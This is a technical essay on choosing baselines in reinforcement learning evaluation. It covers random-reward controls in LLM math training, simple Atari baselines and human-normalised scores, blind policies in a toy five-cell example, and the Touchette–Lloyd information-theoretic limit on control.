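Comparing a trained model with its pretrained checkpoint shows the total effect of reinforcement learning, but some of that effect may not depend on the rewards being correct. To check this, Shao and colleagues trained copies of the same model on the same problems with different rewards. After 300 training steps, the copy trained with correct rewards had gained 29.1 points on MATH-500, while a copy that had a 50% chance of a reward for each answer, right or wrong, had gained 21.4. A copy rewarded only for matching selected wrong answers gained 24.1.

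The copy trained with random rewards is another baseline between the pretrained model and the trained one. The total gain of 29.1 points can be split as it is for checkpoints, with 21.4 points from training with uninformative rewards and 7.7 from the information about which answers were correct. If the pretrained model were the only baseline, the whole gain would look like the result of learning from correct answers.

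The proportions were very different for other models and on a newer benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

It's surprising that random rewards have any effect. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards in their group. With random rewards, any answer is as likely to be above average as below, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.75 can rise to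 0.9. They argue that this favours habits the model already has. One such habit in this model is writing solutions as code without running it, which rose from 65 percent of answers to over 90 percent.

Using code more often can explain only part of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. If those rates stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 90 percent would add about 8 points. Raising it to 100 percent would add 11.5, which would still leave about 9.9 points of the 21.4-point gain unexplained.

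Other researchers dispute the role of clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that its bias is too small to teach the model anything directly, although it makes the outputs less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance. A later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from partial text, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. The review considers the question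 open, partly because the studies used different prompts and models.

A more recent experiment suggests that contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained successive checkpoints of the model OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems, using correct rewards in some runs and random rewards in others. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens (pieces of text), neither reward helped, with mean gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly afterwards, 5 billion tokens into a phase with more specialised text, random rewards added 26.8 points.

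In a separate test, Mao and colleagues trained the last two of these checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since the training data were the same, the difference must come from what the models had already learned. Current scores don't always reflect this earlier learning. Two checkpoints that both solved 3.5 percent of the problems reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards. They are equivalent as baselines for a finished policy, even though one had learned much more that further training could use.

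Mao and colleagues also proved that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct if each reward is independent of the problem, the answer and everything earlier in training. The problems can still help. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised one checkpoint's score from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent. When they also removed the instruction, the score never exceeded 23 percent.

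A random-reward control needs many runs. The mean gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve checkpoints from the specialised phase, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Picking the best run instead of averaging would reintroduce the information the control was meant to exclude, because the analyst needs the correct answers to identify the best run.

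## How the choice of baseline changes results on Atari games

An Atari study from 2012 shows how much the baseline can matter, even though its agents are now obsolete. Bellemare and colleagues ran five learning agents and three kinds of simple baseline on 55 games and published the average scores, so anyone can compare the agents against a different baseline and check which results still hold.

The study introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. All five agents learned with SARSA(λ), which predicted each action's future reward from a weighted sum of features. The agents differed mainly in those features. Two recorded which colours appeared where on the screen, one tried to detect objects, one compressed the screen with random projections, and one read the console's 1,024 bits of memory.

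Each agent trained on a game for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. The experimenters repeated this 30 times and averaged the scores. An episode ended when the game ended or after five minutes. The experimenters tuned the agents' settings on five of the games and used the other 50 only for testing.

Random chose among the 18 joystick actions at random, and Const took the same action throughout a game. Perturb took one fixed action 95 percent of the time and otherwise acted at random. For Const and Perturb, the published score is for whichever action did best in that game.

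### What a game score leaves out

These experiments recorded game scores rather than the fraction of time spent in a target set, so the scores are only a proxy for convergence here. Very different behaviour can earn the same score. In Tennis, for example, a policy that never serves and one that wins exactly half the points both score 0. Every episode also begins with the same reset, so the score doesn't show how wide a range of starting states the policy could handle.

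Points also accumulate over time. In games where the agent never dies, raising the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes makes the score about six times higher (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*), but it would hardly change a convergence score.

Game scores have an advantage over a target set that an analyst picks, because nobody could have chosen them to suit the policy. The games' designers decided what earns points decades before anyone trained these agents.

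### How many games the learners won

The table counts the games in which a learner's average was higher than the baseline's. The first column of counts uses the best of the five learners in each game. The second uses only BASS, a colour-based agent that had the top score more often than any other.

| Baseline | Best of five learners | BASS alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52 of 55 | 47 of 55 |
| Best Perturb policy | 46 of 55 | 41 of 55 |
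| Best constant action | 44 of 55 | 42 of 55 |
| All three | 39 of 55 | 31 of 55 |

Bellemare and colleagues report that the best learner beat all three baselines in 40 games, but the correct count is 39. They may have included Skiing, where the best learner and every baseline scored 0.0.

The best learner and the best constant action have the same advantage as the best setting of the heater dial, because each was picked after the results were known. Luck has little effect on either figure. The emulator is deterministic, so holding one action produces the same game every time, and each learner's figure averages 15,000 episodes. Someone who had to choose one learner for all 55 games could expect figures closer to the BASS column, though even choosing BASS relies on the results.

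A simple baseline also beat every learner in three of the five tuning games. The best constant action did so in Beam Rider and Freeway, and the best Perturb policy did so in Freeway and Space Invaders.

Whether Random or Const is harder to beat depends on the game. The best constant action scored higher than Random in 27 games, lower in 25, and the same in three.

### Four games in detail

The learner in this table is the best of the five, and its credit is the difference in points.

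| Game | Random | Best constant action | Best learner | Credit against Random | Credit against constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 23.9 | −0.1 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | −1.9 |
| Journey Escape | −18,201.7 | 0.0 | −8,441.0 | 9,760.7 | −8,441.0 |
| Boxing | −1.5 | −25.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 69.0 |

In Tennis, Random did about as badly as a player who loses every point of a 6–0 set. The no-op policy lost no points because it never played, and the learners' averages were all −0.1 or −0.2. Bellemare and colleagues note that winning a point takes fairly elaborate behaviour, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing one. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, an agent that explores at random loses far more points than it wins, so it learns not to serve. The learners probably converged on never starting the match, which the no-op policy does without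 any training, so their credit of 23.9 against Random could be mistaken for mastery of the game.

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Random scored 0.0 because its upward and downward moves mostly cancelled out. The best constant action, presumably "up", scored 21.0, and the best Perturb policy scored 22.5. The learners scored between 11.3 and 19.1, so they had learned to cross the road but did it less often than a policy whose moves don't depend on the cars. UCT, a more powerful method that tries out moves on a perfect copy of the game, averaged only 0.4 points. It searched at most five seconds ahead, which may have been too short to find the reward for a crossing.

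*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o quickly identified moving up the road as the right strategy and scored 21 points, the same as the best constant action, without any training on the game. Its credit is therefore 21 against the Random score from 2012 and 0 against the best constant action, though the two experiments may have used different settings.

In Journey Escape, the player steers a rock band past fans and promoters who take its money. The best learner lost less than half as much as Random, so it had learned something about avoiding them. The no-action policy still did better than the best learner, because it lost nothing. The best Perturb policy lost 10,693.9 points, so a few random presses were apparently enough to cause losses. UCT averaged 7,683.3, which shows that positive scores were possible.

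Boxing reverses the pattern, because random play is the stricter baseline. Repeating the best single action loses by 25 points, while random play loses by 1.5, so using the best constant action as the baseline would add 23.5 points to a learner's measured gain. The agent that read the console's memory won by 44.0. The four agents that saw only the screen scored between −2.8 and 15.5, and a human beginner averaged −2.

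### Scores as a percentage of human play

Points in Boxing and points in Journey Escape have nothing in common, so researchers usually rescale scores before averaging them. The standard formula is

(agent − random) / (human − random)

The numerator is the agent's average score minus the random policy's, and the denominator is a human tester's average score minus the random policy's, all in the same game. An agent gets 0 if it does as well as random play and 1, or 100 percent, if it does as well as the human.

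Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, list random and human scores for 57 games. Putting the best constant actions of 2012 into the formula with those reference scores gives some odd results:

| Game | Best constant action | Random reference | Human reference | Share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 0.0 | −18.55 | −16.4 | 863% |
| Tennis | 0.0 | −23.84 | −8.3 | 153% |
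| Robotank | 17.0 | 2.16 | 11.9 | 152% |
| Centipede | 16,527.0 | 2,090.87 | 12,017.0 | 145% |
| Ice Hockey | −1.0 | −11.15 | 0.9 | 84% |
| Freeway | 21.0 | 0.01 | 29.6 | 71% |

In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human tester scored only 2.15 points more than random play. A policy that refuses to play avoids random play's 18.55-point loss, so its normalized score is more than eight times the human tester's.

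These percentages are only rough because they mix two protocols. With the same reference scores, the 2012 Random policy gets 125 percent of human in Atlantis and 113 percent in Video Pinball, though it should get 0 percent in every game. It drew a new action on every frame, whereas many later experiments hold each action for four frames, begin each episode with up to 30 idle actions, and allow 30 minutes of play instead of five. The figures for Robotank and Centipede could change a lot under a single protocol. The figures for Tennis and Double Dunk would probably change less, since a policy that does not play should score 0 with either time limit.

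Replacing the random score with the no-op score isn't enough to fix the problem. In Tennis, the human tester scored −8.3, which is below the no-op policy's 0, so the denominator would be negative. An agent that lost by 16.6 points would score 200 percent of human performance, and one that won by 8.3 would score −100 percent. The human reference would have to change as well. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest using world records, but they found no registered record for Tennis or Double Dunk.

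### How a new zero point can reverse a ranking

As in the five-cell example, changing the baseline can't change which agent did better within one game, as long as the top reference stays above the zero point. But it can change which agent has the higher average over several games.

Take two games with a top reference score of 12 in each. Agent A scores 10 in both. Agent B scores 8 in the first and 11 in the second. If the baseline scores 0 in both games, the averages are

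A: (10/12 + 10/12) / 2 = 0.83
B: (8/12 + 11/12) / 2 = 0.79

Now suppose that a different baseline scores 0 in the first game and 9 in the second. The second game's range shrinks from 12 points to 3, and the averages become

A: (10/12 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.58
B: (8/12 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.67

Agent B now leads, although neither agent played differently. A point in the second game used to be worth 1/12 and is now worth 1/3, so B's one-point lead there outweighs A's two-point lead in the first game. A leads only when the second game's zero point, z, is below 6, because 2/12 is then greater than 1/(12 − z).

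The choice of zero point therefore also determines how much each game counts. A game where the baseline scores close to the top reference gets a heavy weight, so a small difference between agents in that game can decide the overall ranking. Under the usual convention, this happens with Double Dunk, where one point is worth 47 percent of the gap between the baseline and human scores, compared with about 3 percent in Freeway.

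### Using 37 baselines at once

Bellemare and colleagues considered several ways to put games on a common scale. They first tried dividing each score by the absolute value of the random policy's score. Random play in Freeway earns almost nothing, so learners with 10 to 20 points got normalized scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learner got a normalized score above 1.

Another option is to rescale each game's scores so that the worst learner gets 0 and the best gets 1. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether the best learner played well. In Venture, BASS gets a 1 for averaging 66 points, while the human reference score in *Atari-5* is 1,187.5.

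The third method uses the whole set of simple baselines. There are 37 of them in each game: Random, 18 constant actions and 18 Perturb policies. If b_min is the lowest of their scores and b_max the highest, an agent with score s gets

(s − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

A result above 1 means that the agent beat all 37 simple policies. The best learner in Freeway gets 19.1/22.5, or 0.85. In Tennis the best learner gets at least 0.996 but less than 1, so the scale correctly shows that some simple policy did slightly better. The human-normalised formula gives the same Tennis learner 153 percent. In Boxing the best learner gets well over 1, as it should.

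The method removes the need to choose between Random and Const, and a score of 1 has a clear meaning. A score of 0 is less useful because it depends on the worst policy in the set. Adding a worse policy would raise every score below 1 and lower every score above 1.

A narrow range of baseline scores also causes problems. In Zaxxon, the 37 baselines scored between 0 and 2 points, so the learner with 3,365.1 points gets a score of about 1,683. That one game made the learner look far better than the others when Bellemare and colleagues averaged over all games, but not when they used the median. In Venture, all 37 baselines appear to have scored 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Counting the games in which a learner scores above 1 avoids most of these problems, because it uses only b_max.

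### Later agents and the same zero point

Agents have become much better since 2012. Aitchison and colleagues list median scores of 20.41 times human level for MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, and 19.76 times for Agent57. The best agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) had a median of 4.1 times human level over 56 games and a mean of 31.3 times. The mean is much higher because a few games with very high scores dominate it.

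In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) used ten especially difficult games to test an agent that learns from a single stream of play. Its median score was 0.69 of human level, and none of the agents they compared earned a positive score in Pitfall!. Random play in that game loses 229 points on average, according to the reference scores in *Atari-5*, so an agent that scored 0 by avoiding every hazard would reach 3.4 percent of human level on a scale that starts at random play.

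These scores also depend on the upper reference score. Toromanoff and colleagues kept random play as the zero point but replaced the human tester's score with the human world record. On this scale, their best agent, which combined two leading methods, had a median score of only 3.1 percent.

The choice of zero point usually makes little difference for an agent that scores far above both the zero point and the human score. An agent with 400 points in Breakout has a human-normalized score of 1,384 percent if the zero point is random play and 1,444 percent if it is the best constant action from 2012. The choice makes a large difference in games where the best possible scores are close to human scores. An agent with 25 points in Freeway scores 84 percent with random play as the zero point and 47 percent with the constant action.

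Human-normalised evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still generally use random play as the baseline. *ANO* (2026) and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) both state the standard formula, and *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses random and human reference scores. Researchers often copy these scores from earlier papers instead of running the random policy themselves. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) says that its reference values do not come from its own runs and attributes them to a 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues. *Atari-5* lists the same human scores for the games that both papers cover, but credits them to a 2020 paper and says that they differ from the 2015 scores.

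Reference scores copied from earlier work may not fit a new experiment. For Elevator Action, *ANO* uses a random score of 0 and a human score of 3,000. But random play averaged 1,040.9 points in that game in 2012, which would count as 35 percent of human performance on this scale.

The Tennis problem also persists. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an agent that averaged −11.9 in Tennis and gives it a human-normalized score of 0.37. With the reference scores in *Atari-5*, it would get 0.77. The lower figure fits a human score of +8.3 instead of −8.3, so somebody may have dropped a minus sign. Both figures are well above zero, even though the agent lost by about 12 points and the no-action policy of 2012 lost by none.

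*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) ran its own random baseline instead of copying one. It tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 games, including Tennis, Freeway, Journey Escape and Boxing. Each model played ten 30-second runs per game, and the emulator paused while the model chose its next actions. Random play ranked near the bottom overall. Agents trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games for which the researchers could find one.

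One of their tests of whether a game is informative is whether the best model clearly beats random play. In 2012, a policy that did nothing would have easily beaten random play in Tennis and Journey Escape, and so would a policy that held a single action in Freeway. This matters for the benchmark because its software substitutes a no-op for any answer it can't read. A model that produced only unreadable answers would play as the no-op policy, and it might outscore random play in Tennis. Running the no-op policy and the other constant-action policies alongside the random one would show whether any of them beats random play, without querying a model.

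## Policies that act without observing, and the part disturbances play

A blind policy chooses actions without observing the state. The simplest kind repeats one action, which in the Atari game Freeway was enough to outscore every learning agent of 2012. Other blind policies choose actions at random or follow a fixed schedule of actions. The strongest blind policy is the one with the highest convergence score.

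The no-op, constant-action and random policies are all blind, so none of them can outscore the strongest blind policy. A trained policy therefore never gets more credit when measured against the strongest blind policy than against any of those three, and any credit it still gets must come from observing the state.

In the five-cell row, one schedule plays R, then L, then N forever:

| Starting cell | after R | after L | after N |
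|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Every start leads to cell 2, and N keeps the ball there. Automata theorists call such a sequence a synchronizing word. The schedule scores 1, the same as the trained policy, so the credit for observing is zero. The trained policy uses its observations, since it plays R on one ledge and L on the other, but a policy can solve this row without them.

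The flat row has a perfect schedule too. Four R's bring the ball to cell 4 from anywhere, two L's bring it back to cell 2, and N holds it there. The trained policy scored 0.8 on that row, so its credit against the schedule is −0.2.

Schedules like these work only while nothing unexpected happens. The timer that runs the heater for 12 minutes in every 23 matches the thermostat when the outdoor temperature is 8 °C. If it drops to 0 °C, the timer lets the room cool to 12 °C, while the thermostat runs the heater longer and keeps the room near 20 °C.

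### The five-cell row with disturbances

Suppose that each step has a 0.01 probability of a disturbance, which puts the ball on a randomly chosen ledge instead of its normal move. The trained policy needs two steps to return the ball to cell 2, so the ball is there whenever neither of the last two steps had a disturbance, and the score is 0.99², or 0.980. The checkpoint can return the ball only from the left ledge, so it scores half as much, 0.490.

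The no-op policy now scores 0, because the first disturbance strands the ball and later ones only move it from ledge to ledge. Constant L and constant R still score 0, and the schedule that plays R and L once and then N forever also scores 0.

For the random policy, let m be the fraction of time the ball spends in the three middle cells. The ball is there after a step if no disturbance occurred and it was either there already or left a ledge, which has probability 1/3:

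m = 0.99 · (m + (1 − m)/3)

This gives m = 0.971. From a middle cell, the ball lands in cell 2 with probability 0.99/3, so the random policy scores 0.320.

Adding disturbances lowers the mean score of untrained policies from 0.235 to 0.087. Without disturbances, untrained policies averaged 0.088 when the ball started on a ledge. With disturbances, every ball keeps returning to a ledge wherever it starts, and the interruptions lower the score slightly further.

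A blind policy can recover from disturbances by repeating its pushes. Consider the cycle R, L, then n N's. Number its steps from 0, so that R is step 0 and L is step 1. After any later step j, the ball is in cell 2 if there has been no disturbance since the cycle began, which has probability 0.99^(j+1). It is also there if the last disturbance replaced the R and put the ball on the right ledge, because the L then pushes it off. That has probability 0.005 · 0.99^j. Adding the two and averaging over the cycle gives the score:

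0.995 · (0.99² + 0.99³ + … + 0.99^(n+1)) / (n + 2)

Frequent pushing disturbs a settled ball, while infrequent pushing leaves a stranded ball stuck for longer. The score is 0.68 with 5 N's and 0.71 with 60, and it peaks at 0.807 with 19. Placing the R and the L about ten steps apart instead of together adds only 0.0002 to the score.

| Policy | Score without disturbances | Score with disturbances | Trained policy's credit with disturbances |
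|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 0.980 | – |
| Best repeated schedule | 1 (R, L once) | 0.807 | 0.173 |
| Frozen checkpoint | 0.8 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.660 |
| Untrained (mean) | 0.235 | 0.087 | 0.893 |
| No-op | 0.6 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Constant L or R | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |

Adding disturbances reverses the ranking of the no-op and random policies, because the random policy's constant pushing, a handicap without disturbances, now gets the ball off the ledges.

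The no-op policy's long-run score would be 0 even at a rate of one disturbance per million steps, because a single disturbance is enough to strand the ball permanently. But a test of 1,000 steps would rarely include a disturbance, and the analyst would report a score of about 0.6. The analyst therefore has to choose the run length based on the disturbance rate.

The credit for observing also depends on the probability of a disturbance. Against the best schedule of this form, the credit is 0.06 at a probability of 0.001, 0.17 at 0.01, and 0.36 at 0.1. It drops to about 0.18 at 0.5, because even the trained policy then keeps the ball in cell 2 only a quarter of the time.

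### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A theorem from control theory limits how much a policy can gain by observing. Touchette and Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), they gave a second proof and worked out when the limit is exact.

The theorem covers a single step. Let X be the state before the action, A the action and X′ the state afterward. With H(X) for the entropy of the state in bits, the theorem says that

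H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A)

The left side is the entropy reduction, or how much more concentrated the states become. B is the largest entropy reduction a blind policy can achieve in one step, from any starting distribution. I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between state and action, or how much information the action carries about the state. It is zero for a blind policy. Each bit of this information therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond B.

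The proof starts by sorting the runs according to the action taken. Among the runs with action a, the policy behaves exactly like a blind policy that always plays a, except that the starting states have the distribution they have when the policy chooses a. By the definition of B, the entropy within this group cannot fall by more than B. Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ B

Mixing the groups back together cannot lower the entropy, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A), and therefore H(X|A) − H(X′) ≤ B. Adding the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides gives the theorem.

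Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the limit with a single bit. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy can leave it alone or flip it. A blind policy can't reduce the uncertainty, since both actions only rearrange the two states, so B is 0. A policy that observes the bit and flips it whenever it is 1 always ends at 0. It removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information, which is exactly the limit. If its sensor is wrong 11 percent of the time, both numbers fall to 0.5 bits. If the policy could also set the bit to 0 regardless of its value, B would be 1 and the policy wouldn't need to observe the bit.

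Some systems need observation even without outside disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, x(k+1) = r · x(k) · (1 − x(k)), which is chaotic at r = 3.7825. A state exactly at the map's fixed point, near 0.7355, would stay there, but any small error grows by a factor of about 1.78 per step, so an error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in about eight steps. To stop this growth, a controller needs at least log₂ 1.78, or 0.83, bits of information per step. In their simulation, a controller making small adjustments to r held the state near the fixed point from step 50 to step 150, and chaos resumed as soon as they switched it off.

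### What the theorem leaves out

B is defined using the starting distribution that suits the blind policy best, even if the real system never starts that way, so the limit is often loose. In the five-cell row without disturbances, N rolls the ball from any of the three middle cells into the same cell, so B is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. From five equally likely starting cells, the trained policy's first action removes only 0.95 bits. This is less than B, so the theorem doesn't require the policy to use any information, although its actions carry 1.37 bits about the ball's position.

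*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, gives an example in which the action is a guess at a 5-bit string. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. B is 1 bit, because a blind policy reduces entropy the most when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or the one it guesses. A policy that sees the first four bits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem gives a lower bound of 1.17 bits on the information this policy uses, and the true figure is 4 bits. Testing the same policy only on strings that end in 1 raises the lower bound to 3 bits.

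*Proof Explained* shows that the theorem would be false if it compared both policies from the same starting distribution. Suppose the string is equally likely to be either of two known strings, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. A policy that sees the string always guesses correctly and removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind policy guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. Its best entropy reduction from this start is therefore −2.48 bits, and the altered inequality would require 1 ≤ −1.48. The actual theorem uses B = 0, the reduction a blind policy achieves when the string is known in advance, and it holds with equality.

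The theorem is also hard to extend to many steps. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, describes the many-step version as very weak. That version compares the advantage over the best blind policy with the sum of the mutual information between state and action at each step, and it guarantees only that some policy stays within that sum. A particular policy may exceed it because the sum omits the connection between earlier observations and the current action. Applying the one-step theorem repeatedly is valid but adds B at every step. Ten steps in the five-cell row would then allow 15.8 bits of blind reduction, although the ball's position never has more than 2.32 bits of entropy.

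Mutual information can also be positive for a policy that never observes anything. Suppose a random policy on the flat row holds each action it draws for 100 steps. While it holds R, the ball is nearly always at the right end, because earlier R's pushed it there. The action and position therefore share more than half a bit of information. Touchette and Lloyd give another version of the inequality for successive steps that conditions every term on the controller's past actions.

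A policy can lower entropy without reaching a target. From an even start in the undisturbed row, constant L leaves the ball in cell 1 with probability 0.8 and in cell 0 with probability 0.2, which removes 1.6 bits of entropy, compared with 0.95 bits for the no-op policy. Yet constant L never keeps the ball in cell 2, while the no-op policy does so from three of the five starts. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in their first paper that control requires more than the ability to limit entropy, which they called a prerequisite.

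### From low entropy to a goal

Bania replaced entropy with a cost, which can express a goal. A policy's expected cost can be lower than the best blind policy's by at most ρ(I), where I is the mutual information between the states and actions over the whole run. ρ never decreases as I increases, and ρ(0) = 0. Unlike B, this comparison uses the same starting distribution for both policies. If the cost is 1 outside the target and 0 inside, beating the best blind policy requires information about the state.

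This result is less informative than it looks, because Bania defines ρ(s) as the largest improvement any policy can achieve with at most s units of information. Calculating a numerical value for ρ(s) requires further assumptions. In one of his examples, a controller measures a position through a noisy sensor and makes one correction to bring the position to zero. If the noise has the same variance as the position, the best controller halves the expected squared error, using half a bit of information.

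In 2026, a research fellow extended the theorem to goals in a different way. The analyst specifies a goal distribution over outcomes, and a policy's loss is the KL divergence from that goal to the outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the starting states. If a policy always meets the goal, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least the best blind policy's loss. If it sometimes misses, the inequality includes a correction term. Both policies face the same distribution of starting states, and an iterative procedure can approximate the best blind policy's loss.

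The fellow's example is someone who must go out dressed for the weather when rain and sunshine are equally likely. A blind policy can do no better than flip a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A policy that always dresses correctly must therefore use at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem gives no useful bound here, because a blind policy can remove all the uncertainty without meeting the goal by staying at home, which produces the same outcome in any weather.

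In a similar problem, the ball is equally likely to be on either ledge and the goal is to get it off. How much a policy needs to observe depends on whether it has time to try both actions. With one step, a blind policy succeeds half the time, so a policy that always succeeds needs at least 1 bit of information. With two steps, R followed by L always succeeds, so the policy needs none.

Simply replacing entropy in the original theorem with a measure of distance from a goal doesn't work. In a discussion of the theorem, a reader tried cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome using a fixed reference distribution, which can represent a utility function. The mutual information term vanished, leaving only the statement that no policy can improve on the best blind policy with its best starting distribution.

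This is true but trivial, because expected utility is an average over pairs of starting state and action, and some pair gives the largest improvement. The blind policy can start in that state every time and always take the matching action. If the task is to open a lock, the definition lets the blind policy assume a particular password and enter it. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it isn't a simple average over outcomes.

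A blind policy may also embody a lot of knowledge about how its environment works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this knowledge in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They assume that all possible transition rules for an environment with n states and m actions are equally likely, and prove that seeing an optimal deterministic policy reveals exactly n · log₂ m bits about the rules, for any reward that isn't constant. With five states and three actions, that is 7.9 bits. A policy that takes the same action in every state reveals just as much if it is optimal, even though its actions contain no information about the current state.

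### A memorised sequence of joystick moves

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and its emulator was deterministic, so a given sequence of actions always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploited this. It stored the histories it had tried in a tree and followed the best one found so far, occasionally taking random actions to search for a better one. In a deterministic game, this amounts to replaying a memorised sequence of moves.

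In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues tested it again on five games, alongside the 2015 deep-learning agent DQN and a SARSA(λ) agent with newer hand-designed features. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over its last 100 episodes.

They then added "sticky actions" to the emulator. At every frame, the emulator had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This doesn't move anything on the screen directly, but it soon puts the game in a state that a memorised sequence wasn't made for.

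| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, the Brute lost 62 to 100 percent of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11 percent. The SARSA(λ) agent lost up to 19 percent, so sticky actions may make some games slightly harder even for agents that respond to the screen.

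Other blind policies can outscore the Brute. In Freeway, the Brute averaged 1.1 points, while the best constant action had scored 21.0 in the 2012 experiments. Using the Brute as the only blind baseline would greatly overstate how much DQN gained from watching the traffic. The score of a sequence found by search is only a lower bound on what blind policies can achieve.

Other researchers had tried to discourage memorisation by varying how the game starts, using either a random number of idle actions or positions taken from human play. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still perform well under both schemes because the rest of the game is deterministic. In Freeway, idle actions at the start have no effect. The ball's schedule of R, L, N shows why variety at the start may not be enough, since it works from all five cells but fails after the first disturbance.

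Preparing for disturbances hurts performance when none occur. The repeated schedule that scores 0.807 in the disturbed row scores 0.905 in the undisturbed row, because it keeps pushing a ball that has already settled. Machado and colleagues reproduce a similar result for two versions of an Atari agent based on evolved networks. The version trained with random perturbations did worse than a memorising version in the deterministic games, but held up better when the games became unpredictable.

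### Withholding observations from trained robots

Comparing a policy with the strongest blind policy requires searching for that blind policy. A test that takes less work is to interrupt the trained policy's observations. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* (Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman, 2025) does this with simulated robots whose policies plan several actions at a time. Normally such a policy can observe at every step and revise its plan. The experimenters made it carry out a longer part of each plan before it could observe again, and measured how much reward it lost.

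Across seven tasks, most of the policies did about as well when they observed every fifth step as when they observed every step. In three table-top tasks (fitting a square nut over a peg, placing a coffee pod in a machine and threading a needle), performance hardly declined even when the policy observed only once, at the beginning. Performance declined more noticeably when the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, spin a wheel with a finger or push a T-shaped block into place.

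These policies were not fully blind, because a single observation at the beginning gave them the position of everything. A schedule made without information about the starting position might fail to find the nut. Krishna and colleagues also note that a policy's actions often go to a low-level controller that measures the robot's own joints. That feedback can continue while the policy receives no observations, as with the built-in controller that holds a robot arm level.

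The test could also exaggerate the value of observing. The policies had learned to act with regular observations, and a policy trained to work without them might lose less. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their results only approximate the best possible behaviour with each pattern of observations.

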